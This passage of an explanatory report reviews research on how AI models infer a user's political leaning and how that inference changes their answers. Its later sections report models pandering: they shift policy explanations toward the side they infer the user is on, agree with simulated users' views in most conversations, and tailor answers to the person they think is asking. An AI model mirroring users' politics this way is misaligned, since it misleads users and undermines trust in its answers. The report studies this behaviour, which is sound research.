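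Letting the program answer "can't tell" reduces the number of both false and correct labels. Suppose it now names a party for only 300 of the 650 partisans, those whose writing gives the clearest evidence, and is right about 270 of them. It also names a party for 60 of the 350 non-partisans.

| | Must name a party | May answer "can't tell" |
|---|---|---|
| People given a party | 1,000 | 360 |
| Correct party | 520 | 270 |
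| Wrong party, or a party for someone without one | 480 | 90 |
| Share of labels that are correct | 52% | 75% |

Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. A campaign trying to reach as many supporters as possible might prefer the forced guesses, while a researcher studying a few hundred reliable cases would prefer the others.

However, people the program marks "can't tell" may still be partisans. Of the 640 people it did not label, 350 are partisans whose writing gave too little evidence. A survey analyst who counted all 640 as independents would estimate that 64% of the population had no party, when the true figure is 35%. To avoid this error, a program needs separate answers for "the text doesn't show it" and "this person favours neither party".

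### Mixed views and little political writing

Most people who are hard to classify write little about politics. In the Twitter study, political words made up 2.6% of the words written by followers of the conservative politicians and 3.0% of those written by followers of the liberal politicians. The share was 0.76% among very conservative and very liberal respondents and 0.36% among people who called themselves moderate.

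Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues also looked for language that distinguished moderates from the two extreme groups, but found almost none apart from a cluster of casual words such as "girls", "ladies" and "dudes". The extreme groups stood out by writing about presidents, laws and terrorism. A program can thus recognise moderates mainly by their lack of political language, so it could mistake a committed partisan who tweets only about football for a moderate.

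The best classifier chose correctly among all seven positions 27.6% of the time, compared with 19.6% for always choosing the largest group. Most errors were one point off. The test left out 399 respondents, a tenth of the total, who had described themselves as "apathetic" or "other". Including them would presumably have made the task harder.

People with cross-cutting views pose a different problem, because they may write about politics constantly. Suppose Ruth, the Democrat who leans right on guns and immigration, posts every day about hospital funding. Since frequent political language is typical of both extremes, a program may classify her as very liberal. More posts on the same subject would make this error look more certain. Describing her politics accurately would require her views on several issues and a result that can show her leaning left on some and right on others.

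How often this happens is unknown. The Twitter survey recorded a general label and the Reddit studies recorded which side a person was on, so their data can't distinguish people who hold a party's usual positions from people like Ruth.

### Writing for an audience

People may also sound more partisan in some company than in others. *Moralizing partisanship when surrounded by copartisans versus in mixed company* (Mamakos, Charlesworth and Finkel, 2025) compared how Reddit users wrote in forums dominated by their own side and in non-political forums with a mixed membership, such as r/Music and r/Parenting. Users counted as left-wing or right-wing if they had at least 10 comments in one side's forums, at least 10 in mixed forums and none in the other side's. The sample included about 672,000 left-wing and 430,000 right-wing users.

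For each side and each setting, the researchers trained a set of word embeddings, in which words used in similar contexts lie close together. They then gave every word two scores, one for its association with Republicans rather than Democrats and one for its association with morality rather than immorality. A strong correlation between the two scores means the users' language links one party with good and the other with bad.

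For left-wing users, the absolute correlation was about the same among allies (0.24) and in mixed forums (0.25). For right-wing users, it fell from 0.40 among allies to 0.12 in mixed forums. In mixed forums, left-wing users associated the right with words such as "homophobic" and "anti-science", while right-wing users associated the left with words such as "arts", "zoo" and "utopia".

A program that relies on moral language about the parties will probably miss more conservatives than liberals in ordinary forums. Mamakos and colleagues didn't test this, and Lee and colleagues report combined scores for the two parties, so their results don't show whether this is true. Conservatives may censor themselves in mixed company, but the data can't establish the cause. The odd list of words for the left also suggests that the measure of partisanship may have been noisier for right-wing users, as the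 researchers note, which would weaken the correlation even if those users had not changed how they wrote.

The study describes groups, and some individuals surely adapt in the opposite direction. A program that processed only their posts from a hobby forum would have a biased sample of what they say about politics.

### Cues that change meaning

A cue can also become misleading while a person's politics stay the same. Tesla's electric cars once appealed especially to environmentally minded liberals, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. Lee and colleagues collected Reddit comments that autumn, and the most common car forum in their data was r/CyberStuck, where people post about Tesla Cybertrucks breaking down. A Democrat who mentioned Tesla there was probably mocking the company.

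Suppose 70% of the people who praised Tesla in one year were Democrats, but only 45% were a few years later. If a program still treated praise for Tesla as a sign of a Democrat, its accuracy for these people would fall from 70% to 45%. Language models face this risk with any shift that happens after their training. Taylor Swift's name, another high-confidence cue in the Reddit data, could also become a weaker one.

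Lee and colleagues' two datasets come from different periods, but the sites differ too much for a comparison to show how quickly cues become outdated. A better test would give one model posts by similar people on the same site, from several years before and after its training ended.

Some people also change sides, so a program that pools many years of someone's posts may assign them to a party they have left. Alkiek and colleagues identified 2,076 Reddit users who declared a new affiliation at least a year after their original one, 56% of them moving from conservative to liberal. Such changes were more common among people who had stated their politics in a comment (2.8%) or through flair (1.6%) than among forum participants (0.2%). The last figure may be low partly because the researchers excluded people who took part in both sides' forums.

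### Other countries and languages

In a country with several large parties, a program can misclassify a text in more ways, and some errors matter less than others. In *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026) trained 13 models to recognise Germany's six main parties. The training data came from parliamentary debates and an official questionnaire that helps voters compare parties. Another language model had reworded these texts in several styles, including that of a tweet.

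The researchers tested the three best models on 535,200 political tweets by 597 members of parliament, with equal numbers from each party. Accuracy was between 50% and 65% on shorter tweets, above 80% on tweets of at least 50 words, and as high as 86.4% on tweets of at least 100 words. Random guessing among six equally common parties would be right about 17% of the time. This is good evidence that the method works in German, but the writers were professional politicians, and most ordinary posts are much shorter than 50 words.

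Schneider and colleagues also turned the party scores into a position from −1 (left) to 1 (right). They placed the parties on a half circle, with the Left party at one end, the economically liberal FDP at the top and the far-right AfD at the other end, and averaged the parties' directions, weighted by score. For a sentence in favour of good daycare and flexible work, one model gave the FDP 0.45, the Greens 0.28 and the Social Democrats 0.27. The FDP scored highest, but the two left-leaning parties together moved the position to −0.33, a leftward lean that a program naming only one party would have missed.

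Which model performed better depended on the kind of German text. EuroBERT-610m scored higher than Gemma-2-2b on held-out debates and questionnaire items, with an F1 of 0.79 against 0.75. But when the researchers used both models to place 33 newspapers on the scale, EuroBERT's average error was 0.42 and Gemma's was 0.19.

In the clearest test on private individuals outside the United States, Alizadeh and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o3 the account names of survey respondents. Of the 1,901 people in the original survey, 43% lived in Britain and 18% in the United States, with most of the others in Canada, Spain, Italy and Portugal. One of the possible answers was "liberal", which in much of continental Europe suggests support for free markets, so some errors may be due more to the labels than to misreadings of people's politics.

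A single left–right scale is also less useful in many countries, because people's social and economic views are nearly unrelated in the median country Ibrahim and colleagues studied.

### Leaning to one party when unsure

A model that has to answer without much evidence may fall back on one party. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the default assumptions of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, by having it generate profiles of people that included their politics. With one type of prompt, it described 499 of 500 men and all 500 women as liberal.

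Studies in which models judge real people have found similar results, though this is a different task from inventing a person. In the study by Loh and colleagues, GPT-4o recognised fewer than half of Trump's supporters from single tweets. In the survey data of Alizadeh and colleagues, it was significantly less accurate on strongly conservative people than on liberals or moderates, though it may have called many of these conservatives moderate.

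Not every model has this lean. On 27 artificial accounts that Alizadeh and colleagues created, GPT-4o did worse on conservatives, o3 did worse on liberals, and a small Llama model recognised no conservatives. The sample is too small to rank the models. GPT-5.4 mini, which Chuai and colleagues used in 2026, placed more than twice as many politically active accounts on the right as on the left, so it does not label everyone liberal.

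Overall accuracy can completely hide a model's lean toward one party. Suppose a sample is half Democrats and half Republicans, and a model finds clear evidence for 40% of each group and labels 90% of those people correctly. If it guesses at random for the rest, it labels 66% of each party correctly. If it calls all the rest Democrats, it labels 96% of Democrats correctly but only 36% of Republicans. Accuracy is 66% either way, and macro F1 falls only from 0.66 to 0.63. Researchers can detect the lean only by reporting the error rate for each party.

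### Confidence and calibration

If a model's confidence were reliable, users could discard its weak guesses. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the labels given with 80% confidence are correct. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's confidence ratings from 1 to 5 did well at ranking its labels by how likely they were to be correct, but converting a rating of 4 into a probability requires measuring how often labels with that rating are correct.

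Numerical probabilities aren't necessarily better. In Denney and DiGiuseppe's comparisons of parties, most of GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were so extreme that they would be calibrated only if the model were wrong in at most about one in a hundred of those cases.

Confidence also doesn't always separate good guesses from bad ones. When Alkiek and colleagues kept only their classifiers' most confident predictions, precision hardly improved. These were older, trained classifiers with at most 20 comments per person, so this doesn't contradict the GPT-4o result, but it does mean a confidence threshold needs testing before anyone relies on it.

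A program that is well calibrated for partisans can also be poorly calibrated for the general public. In the example with 1,000 people, the program was right about 270 of the 300 partisans it labelled, so a stated confidence of 90% would have been perfectly calibrated in a test on partisans. But it labelled 360 people in all, and was right about only 75% of them. To correct the stated confidence, a researcher would need a sample that includes non-partisans and people who seldom write about politics, and would have to check each group separately, because overconfidence about one group can cancel out underconfidence about another.

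## What an assistant learns from a user's conversations

Most of the tests so far used public posts, whose writers had chosen to address an audience. People usually write to an AI assistant to get something done. They may ask it to shorten an email or explain a statistics exercise without ever giving an opinion. Even in the few political conversations that Zu found in public collections, users asked for information, requested drafts or worked through official documents far more often than they stated a view.

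An individual user may therefore give an assistant very little evidence of their politics. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and the median person had 75 conversations. At Zu's rate of 3.9%, about three of those would contain anything political, and quite possibly none would contain a political opinion. This estimate is rough, because Zu's collections are not a random sample of users.

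Events can change how much people reveal. Zu found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, political conversations in the United States became more likely to contain an opinion and more ideologically extreme, though not much more frequent. Conversations elsewhere showed no comparable shift.

### Two weeks of ordinary questions

The best evidence on what a model can infer from everyday use comes from a small study. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 38 students at American colleges a chatbot for two weeks and asked them to use it for any text-based question they would normally put to an AI model. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, and kept everything a student wrote in one continuous conversation. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, with a range of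 14 to 277. Seventeen called themselves liberal or very liberal, 10 moderate, and 11 conservative or very conservative.

Few of the queries were about politics. Twenty students asked for help with writing, and 16 asked about housekeeping and lifestyle. Topics such as geopolitics and political leaders each involved only three students.

After the two weeks, Jain and colleagues gave each student's conversation to GPT 4.1 Mini and to Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. They asked each model to infer as much as possible and write one paragraph giving its best guess at the student's political views. The students then rated the two paragraphs from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate", or marked that a paragraph had inferred none of their views.

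GPT 4.1 Mini's description was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude's for 45%. Both percentages count abstentions as failures, and the models abstained far more often on politics than on personality. Claude's lower figure may therefore be due more to abstaining than to guessing badly. For example, if it had abstained for 14 of the 38 students, its 17 successes would be 71% of its 24 attempts.

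The survey's sample question shows the difference with two models' responses to what appears to be the same conversation. One described the student as pragmatic and evidence-minded, with the balanced outlook of a moderate or independent. The other declined to guess because the conversation had covered only statistics, programming, lab results and professional emails.

The first response is so vague and flattering that many people would accept it as a description of themselves. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, and it makes self-judged accuracy hard to interpret. Suppose a program ignored the conversations and described every student as a thoughtful moderate. The 10 moderates would probably agree. If the 13 students who called themselves simply "liberal" or "conservative" rated the description "somewhat accurate", it would count as accurate for 23 of the 38 students, or 61%. To test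 whether students agree because the model inferred their views or because the description is vague and agreeable, researchers could also show each student a description the model wrote for someone else.

The percentages are also imprecise because there were so few students. The 95% confidence intervals are about 55% to 83% for GPT 4.1 Mini and about 30% to 60% for Claude. The students were also regular users of AI models who knew they were in a study, and six of them withheld some queries from the researchers. An assistant used for months would have more conversations to draw on, and a current model might infer more from the same conversations.

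Inference is much easier when users reveal their politics. Timoneda (2026) found in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that AI systems inferred the overall ideology of scripted users who had revealed a political identity through small talk.

### Whether the explanations changed

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the conversations affected what the models wrote about politics. They asked the models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of 10 topics, including abortion, immigration and taxes, once with a student's conversation in the input and once without. The student rated how similar each explanation was to their own views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar), without being told which was which.

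Leaving out the terms for topic, gender and politics, the researchers' statistical model was

rating = baseline + β₁ × context + β₂ × context × understanding

Here context is 1 if the model had the conversation and 0 if not. Understanding is the student's rating of the model's description of their politics, from −2 (very inaccurate) to 2 (very accurate), with 0 for an abstention.

| | GPT 4.1 Mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
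|---|---|---|
| β₁, having the conversation | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| β₂, each point of understanding | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Neither value of β₁ differed significantly from zero, so simply having the conversation did not reliably bring an explanation closer to the student's views. Both values of β₂ were significantly different from zero. Where the student had called the model's description very accurate, β₂ added about 0.25 points for GPT 4.1 Mini and 0.41 for Claude. An increase of 0.25 is equivalent to one explanation in four moving up one step on the scale.

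The regression includes understanding only for explanations written with the conversation, so differences in how generously students rate can look like an effect of understanding. Suppose one student gives both explanations a 4 and rates the description "very accurate", while another gives both a 3 and marks the description as an abstention. The conversation changed neither student's ratings, yet the regression would show an effect of understanding. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by also plotting how much each student's ratings changed between the two versions. The change still tended to be more positive when the model had understood the student better, so the direction of the result is more believable than its exact size.

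Students gave the two explanations different ratings in 48% of pairs. Some of those differences probably had nothing to do with the student, since a model can propose a different policy each time it answers the same question.

A correct inference about party can also make an answer fit the user's beliefs less well. Ruth votes for Democrats but wants much less immigration. If an assistant infers her party and explains immigration policy from a typical Democrat's viewpoint, the explanation will suit her less than a neutral one would.

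### From one conversation to the next

The application sends the earlier messages in a conversation back to the model with each new one, and the model processes them again, so the assistant doesn't need to store a conclusion about the user. Anything Ruth wrote an hour ago about hospital funding can affect the next answer, even if the model has never produced the word "Democrat". In the student study, all the information came from earlier messages in the conversation.

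Most people start a new chat for each task, so developers add memory to carry information between chats. OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. From April 2024 the model could write individual notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that drew on past chats, and in 2026 it built a new system around that process. The new system combines information from many conversations and revises it over time, for example by changing a planned trip to a past one.

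Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has remembered, and tell it which topics to bring up. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* adds that a separate feature lists the information used to personalise an answer. These tools help a user find a stored statement about politics, but they help less if the model infers the user's politics anew from stored facts that don't mention politics.

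A user's occupation can be a clue to their party. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of AI agents, includes memories that state the user's party and others that state only a job. It uses college professor and real estate broker because an earlier analysis of résumés and voter records had placed them among the most Democratic and most Republican occupations in the United States, respectively. A user could therefore delete every political entry from memory and still leave a good clue to their party in an entry about their job.

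### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what ChatGPT's memory contains, using data that 80 regular users had requested from OpenAI and donated. Most lived in the United States or Europe. ChatGPT had stored a total of 2,050 memories for 65 of them.

Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message with a detectable request such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. Zaman and Hoque also found no detectable request for more than 95% of entries in their four countries, even though they searched in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu as well as English and allowed for misspellings. Both studies could have missed requests in unusual wording, but probably too few to change the overall result.

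Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o check each entry against the definitions in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives special protection to information about political opinions, health, religion, ethnicity and a few other matters. GPT-4o found such information in 7% of the entries, or about 144, and 61% of those involved health. Their text doesn't give a separate count for political opinions, but by GPT-4o's labels they appear in at most 7% of the entries, and probably in far fewer. The labels are rough, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average across the two categories of personal data.

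Another count supports the same conclusion. About half of the entries described something psychological, such as a wish or a feeling, and 11% of those concerned beliefs, or roughly 6% of all entries. But "belief" included people's values and ideas about themselves. Dash and colleagues give the example of a user who relied on ChatGPT for advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

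Searching for political words would not have solved the counting problem. For example, one stored entry recorded that a user had "reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model". The entry came from work on some kind of model of a government and doesn't indicate the user's party.

These counts also cover only the older, individual notes. Only 2,050 of the 22,971 user messages in the conversations with memories triggered one. A background process that draws on whole chats could retain political information that never became a note, and there is no way to tell from the donated notes how often that happens.

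### How a remark becomes a trait

GPT-4o judged that 77% of the entries ChatGPT stored repeated or paraphrased what the user had written, 14% followed logically from it, and 9% had weak support or none. In one example from the last group, ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana" after a user asked for "bands like Nirvana".

The same step could easily record a political belief that the user doesn't hold. If Ruth asks for help with her daughter's debate speech in favour of stricter gun laws, an assistant might store "User supports gun control". A later conversation might include only that note, with no mention of the daughter or the debate.

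Models often turn a user's passing remarks into lasting descriptions of the user. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this by placing a remark about anxiety over numbers or forms in a chat about something else, such as organising a garage or planning a dinner menu. Five models then wrote their own memory notes. The notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms in 78% of cases for Anthropic's Haiku and in 99% or 100% for the other four. Without the remark, they did so in at most 5% of cases.

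However, a model may store a trait without acting on it. The experiment also measured how often a model left important information out of a later answer. Any earlier chat could affect this, so the fair comparison was with the same chat without the remark. Omissions clearly increased only for DeepSeek, by eight percentage points. An experiment on political memory would need the same comparison to separate the effect of a political remark from that of having any earlier conversation.

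Assistants don't always save a user's explicit political opinions to memory. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to give two new ChatGPT accounts opposing sets of opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. When they repeated one-sentence statements up to 10 times, ChatGPT stored nothing. They then discussed each view, gave reasons and answered ChatGPT's questions. For the account with Democratic views, ChatGPT stored support for abortion rights after eight messages, then support for diversity programmes and for gun control after a single sentence each. For the account with Republican views, it had not stored support for gun rights after 11 messages.

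The test can't establish political bias in what ChatGPT remembers, because it used only one account on each side and the researchers raised the topics in a different order for each. When they mentioned guns, only the Democratic account already had a political entry. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time, and the newer background process may select quite different information.

An assistant's memory of a conversation could affect its answers more than the conversation itself. In a separate part of their study, Jain and colleagues asked models about personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counted the answers that did not suggest the writer was at fault. Adding the student's full conversation raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate of such answers by 2 percentage points compared with no context, which was not significant, while adding a short memory profile distilled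 from that conversation raised it by 33 points. The increases for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 12 and 45 points. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

The profiles came with an instruction to respond according to the user's personality, which may account for much of the difference. The political test also didn't use profiles, so we don't know whether memory would have brought the policy explanations closer to the students' views than the conversations did.

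### Partisan information inside a model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can also contain information about politics. Unlike memory, they are temporary, and the model computes them again for each input. The user of an ordinary assistant can't see them.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for signs of a writer's party in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the small Meta model that Lee and colleagues had also tested. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress from 2016 to 2023. When given one tweet at a time and asked for the author's party, the model was right 64.4% of the time.

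Tam then trained probes on the same tweets. Llama 3.1 8B processes text in 32 successive layers, and after each layer it represents each piece of text as a list of 4,096 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

P(Republican) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w · h is the weighted sum of the activations, and b is a constant. Training finds the weights that best predict the known parties. The weights also define a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the probe scores tweets further along it as more Republican.

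The probes' AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and changed little after that. Tam chose layer 18 for further experiments because the signal was already stable there and a change there could still affect later layers. The AUC at layer 18 was 0.945, or 0.935 in cross-validation, where Tam trained the probes on part of the data and tested them on the rest.

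### Why the probe scored so much higher

The 64.4% is an accuracy and the 0.945 is an AUC, so the gap between them is not 30 percentage points. An AUC of 0.935 corresponds to an accuracy of about 86%, still much better than 64.4%, if the two parties are equally common and their scores follow normal distributions with the same spread.

Tam points out that many tweets carry no partisan signal, which lowers accuracy more than AUC. Suppose a third of each party's tweets have no signal and a program separates all the others perfectly. If it guesses on the uninformative third, its accuracy is 83%. AUC is based on pairs of one Republican and one Democratic tweet, and the program has to guess only when both are uninformative. That happens in one pair out of nine, so the AUC is 0.94. But uninformative tweets can't explain the whole gap. For the program's accuracy to be only 64.4%, 71% of the tweets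 would need to be uninformative, and its AUC would then be about 0.75.

The probe also had the advantage of training on well over 100,000 labelled tweets, whereas the prompted model received none. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the words of the same tweets, which would show how much of the probe's success depends on Llama's activations and how much on the labels.

Some of the probe's success may come from recognising authors, as may have happened with the trained classifiers on Debate.org. Tam doesn't mention keeping each politician's tweets together when splitting the data for cross-validation. If the split was random, the probe could have learned a senator's slogans or home state along with the senator's party.

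One of Tam's examples shows how this could happen. Rand Paul, a Republican senator, tweets "Happy Festivus" every December, which Tam cites as a tweet without a partisan signal. A probe trained on several of those tweets, all labelled Republican, could easily classify the next one correctly. Measuring how well the probe recognises party in a stranger's writing would require testing it on politicians left out of training, and then on people who aren't politicians.

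### Changing the output

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model used it, Tam altered the activations at layer 18 while the model was writing. One intervention removed the part of the activations along the probe's direction. The others pushed the activations towards the Republican or the Democratic end of that direction, by 15% to 30% of their overall size.

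Suppose the model computes just two activations, (3, 4), instead of 4,096, and the first number measures position along the partisan direction. Removing that part leaves (0, 4). The list's overall size is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a 20% push is 1 unit. Pushing the original (3, 4) towards the Republican end gives (4, 4), and pushing it towards the Democratic end gives (2, 4). The later layers then use the altered numbers.

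Tam tried this on 150 openings about contested issues. When pushed to the left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" by describing a fairer system that covers every American. When pushed to the right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed an invented quotation to a Republican congressman. The effect extended to some questions that weren't explicitly political. Asked for good places to move to, the model suggested cities such as Portland and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right, but its advice on home energy barely changed.

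The results were less consistent on other prompts. Both pushes produced arguments against repealing Obamacare, and removing the partisan part from the Medicare prompt produced a conservative answer instead of a neutral one. Tam describes recurring patterns and gives examples but doesn't report a success rate for the 150 prompts. The interventions do show that changing this direction can change political content, which a probe alone could not have shown.

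### Text about politics and a model of the user

Tam concludes that the model tailors its output to the partisanship it infers in the user, but the experiments don't test this. Tam trained the probe on tweets and changed the model's activations directly, so the model never answered users with different politics.

A direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets may represent what a text is about and how it is worded, regardless of who sends or reads it. Tam's closer analysis fits this interpretation. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a small number of recurring features, found one feature that responded to Democratic tweets about voting rights and another that responded to Republican tweets about taxes, immigration enforcement and censorship. Both are features of political messages, and a model needs something like them to continue a partisan speech convincingly,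 whoever asked for it.

If Ruth pastes her daughter's speech into a chat, the direction may therefore indicate that the text is Democratic even if the model has not represented Ruth as a supporter of gun control.

Researchers could separate the politics of the text from those of the user by having liberal and conservative users each submit both liberal and conservative texts for proofreading. If the activations reflected only the text, the probe would give a speech the same score whoever submitted it. If the model also represented the user, a probe trained on users' known politics should distinguish liberal from conservative users even when they submitted identical speeches, provided their earlier messages contained some clue. The researchers would then have to remove that information and check whether later answers became less tailored to the user.

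Karadal and Keküllüoğlu describe a similar study of other traits, in which Neplenbroek and colleagues used artificial conversations to examine how models internally represent a user's age, gender, race and socio-economic status. For politics, the students' ratings are still more direct evidence that a model can use what it infers about a person, though they don't show where in the model the inference takes place.

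## How inferred politics changes the answers

Mirroring is a shift in a model's answers towards what it takes to be the user's political side. It is also called ideological mimicry, pandering or sycophancy in individual studies, and estimates of its size vary widely. In one experiment, a single sentence about the user moved more than half of some models' answers from one party's side to the other's. Among real ChatGPT users, the average shift was less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Much of the difference seems to depend on how clear a signal of the user's politics the model received.

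### Loaded words and stated ideology

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Their dataset, POLI-SHIFT, adds political signals to questions from national election surveys. Some prompts differed only in their contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Others contained a loaded premise, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. The rest had a short biography of the user before an ordinary survey question. The researchers placed every answer on a five-point scale from one side of the issue to the other.

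Changing the terms moved the answers by 0.74 points on average, and changing the premise moved them by 1.14. The effect of the terms was largest for the war in Gaza (1.10) and smallest for immigration (0.28).

The premise effect is partly a product of the scoring. In the multiple-choice version, the models had to agree or disagree with separate statements. Suppose a model agrees that immigration helps the economy grow, which scores 4, and also agrees that immigration puts pressure on public services, which scores 2 because the statement favours the other side. That counts as a two-point shift, although the statements are compatible and the model may not have changed its position. The comparison of terms is better controlled because the question stays the same.

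Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also counted how often a change of terms reversed the side a model supported. This happened in 16.9% of question pairs for the seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Reversals were more common in multiple-choice answers (24.0% for open-weight models and 7.3% for closed ones) than in free text (9.8% and 1.2%). The free-text figures are less certain because other language models scored those answers. The free-text rate for open-weight models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% across the three scoring models.

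Nearly all the closed models' reversals came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Which model is used therefore matters more than whether it is open or closed.

A shift after loaded wording is weak evidence that a model inferred anything about the user, since it may just have continued in the question's vocabulary. Biographies are a better test. When the biography stated the user's ideology, the gap between answers to liberals and conservatives was 0.83 to 1.48 points for the open-weight models, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Gemini is missing from this comparison because it gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts, and it failed to answer more often when the user was conservative than when the user was liberal.

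The biographies also gave the user's race, gender, age and education, but these had little effect on the models' answers. Stated ideology explained 10% to 37% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, while no other attribute explained more than 2%. Race and education are related to party among American voters, so the models either didn't infer politics from these attributes or did so without changing their answers much.

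A person's wording and identity can shift an answer in opposite directions. If Ruth, the Democrat who wants much less immigration, writes "illegal immigrants", her wording suggests that she is on the right, even though her party is on the left.

The same behaviour appears outside English-speaking countries. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports on a Brazilian study in which all 21 models moved towards the side the user had declared. Llama 3.1 8B shifted least, while Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 Nano shifted most, and model size alone didn't explain the differences. Answers shifted more on public safety and the economy than on corruption and democratic institutions.

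A few opinions can shift a model's answers as effectively as a political label. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, put four yes-or-no political questions into the prompt, with answers typical of the left or of the right, and then had models answer questions on other subjects. Larger and newer models generalised from the four answers and shifted in the expected direction, especially on economic questions. Assigning a left-wing or right-wing role in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, had little effect on most models. The four examples also showed what format to use, so the models may have been continuing a pattern without attributing the opinions to a user.

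### The person who seems to be asking

Political questionnaires place most language models left of centre. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether this result depends on who seems to be asking. They collected 30,990 answers from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For survey questions, they recorded whether each model's answers were closer to those of Americans who lean Democratic or Republican.

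On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77%. Adding the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before each question lowered that share to between 14% and 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. The same sentence with "progressive Democrat" raised the share from its original level to between 85% and 93%. Measured by the distance between the models' answers and the survey respondents', the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

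Törnberg and Schimmel think the asymmetry arises because the models had less room to move left, rather than because they defer more to conservatives. Their percentages fit this explanation, since the two shifts are about equal relative to the room available. At the midpoints of the reported ranges, the progressive sentence raises the share from 73.5% to 89%, which is 58% of the distance to 100%. The conservative sentence lowers it from 73.5% to 28.5%, which is 61% of the distance to zero.

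The researchers themselves argue that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weaker evidence because it comes from only six models. Such a correlation also appears automatically if all the models end up in roughly the same place, since those that started further away must have moved more.

Models don't always move further to the right than to the left. In POLI-SHIFT, wording that favoured the side liberals tend to take moved answers by 0.74 points from the baseline, compared with 0.23 for wording that favoured the other side. But the baseline questions differed from the loaded ones in more than their slant, so this result is not conclusive.

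Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no information about that person, the models chose the answer Democrats preferred 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a declared progressive and 19% for a declared conservative. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the unknown person mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that an ordinary political questionnaire partly measures how a model adapts to the kind of person who gives questionnaires.

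This would explain part of the models' apparent lean, but a model may also report that people want to hear whatever answer it would have given anyway. A model could also take "As a conservative Republican" in the sentence about the user as a request to answer in that role, and some of the shift would then come from following an instruction. This would be less of a problem with a biography, or with a user whose politics come up in conversation.

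### Politics revealed in conversation

In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, then asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. The experiment included 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. Timoneda counted an answer that took no position as a refusal.

On abortion, the systems differed too much for an average to describe any of them. OpenAI's GPT answered every kind of user and matched their politics, while Google's Gemma refused to answer anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time, without adopting their position, and almost never answered anyone else. xAI's Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

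Whether a system mirrored the user's views depended as much on the topic as on the system. Every system agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that didn't mirror users on abortion were capable of doing so. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six took the same position with every user.

Grok also adapted its answers on gun control to users who had talked only about abortion, in effect predicting their views on gun control from their stated views on abortion.

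### Simulated users who never name their side

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) made the users' politics less explicit. A DeepSeek model played five characters, ranging from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, who never said that they were liberal or conservative. Each character talked to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and to Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines, in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The researchers repeated each combination of character and tone 100 times.

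*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots came to agree with the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. The researchers told each character playing a user to end the chat with one codeword once it had convinced the chatbot and another if it saw no hope of doing so. These percentages therefore depend on the characters' own judgment of whether they had succeeded.

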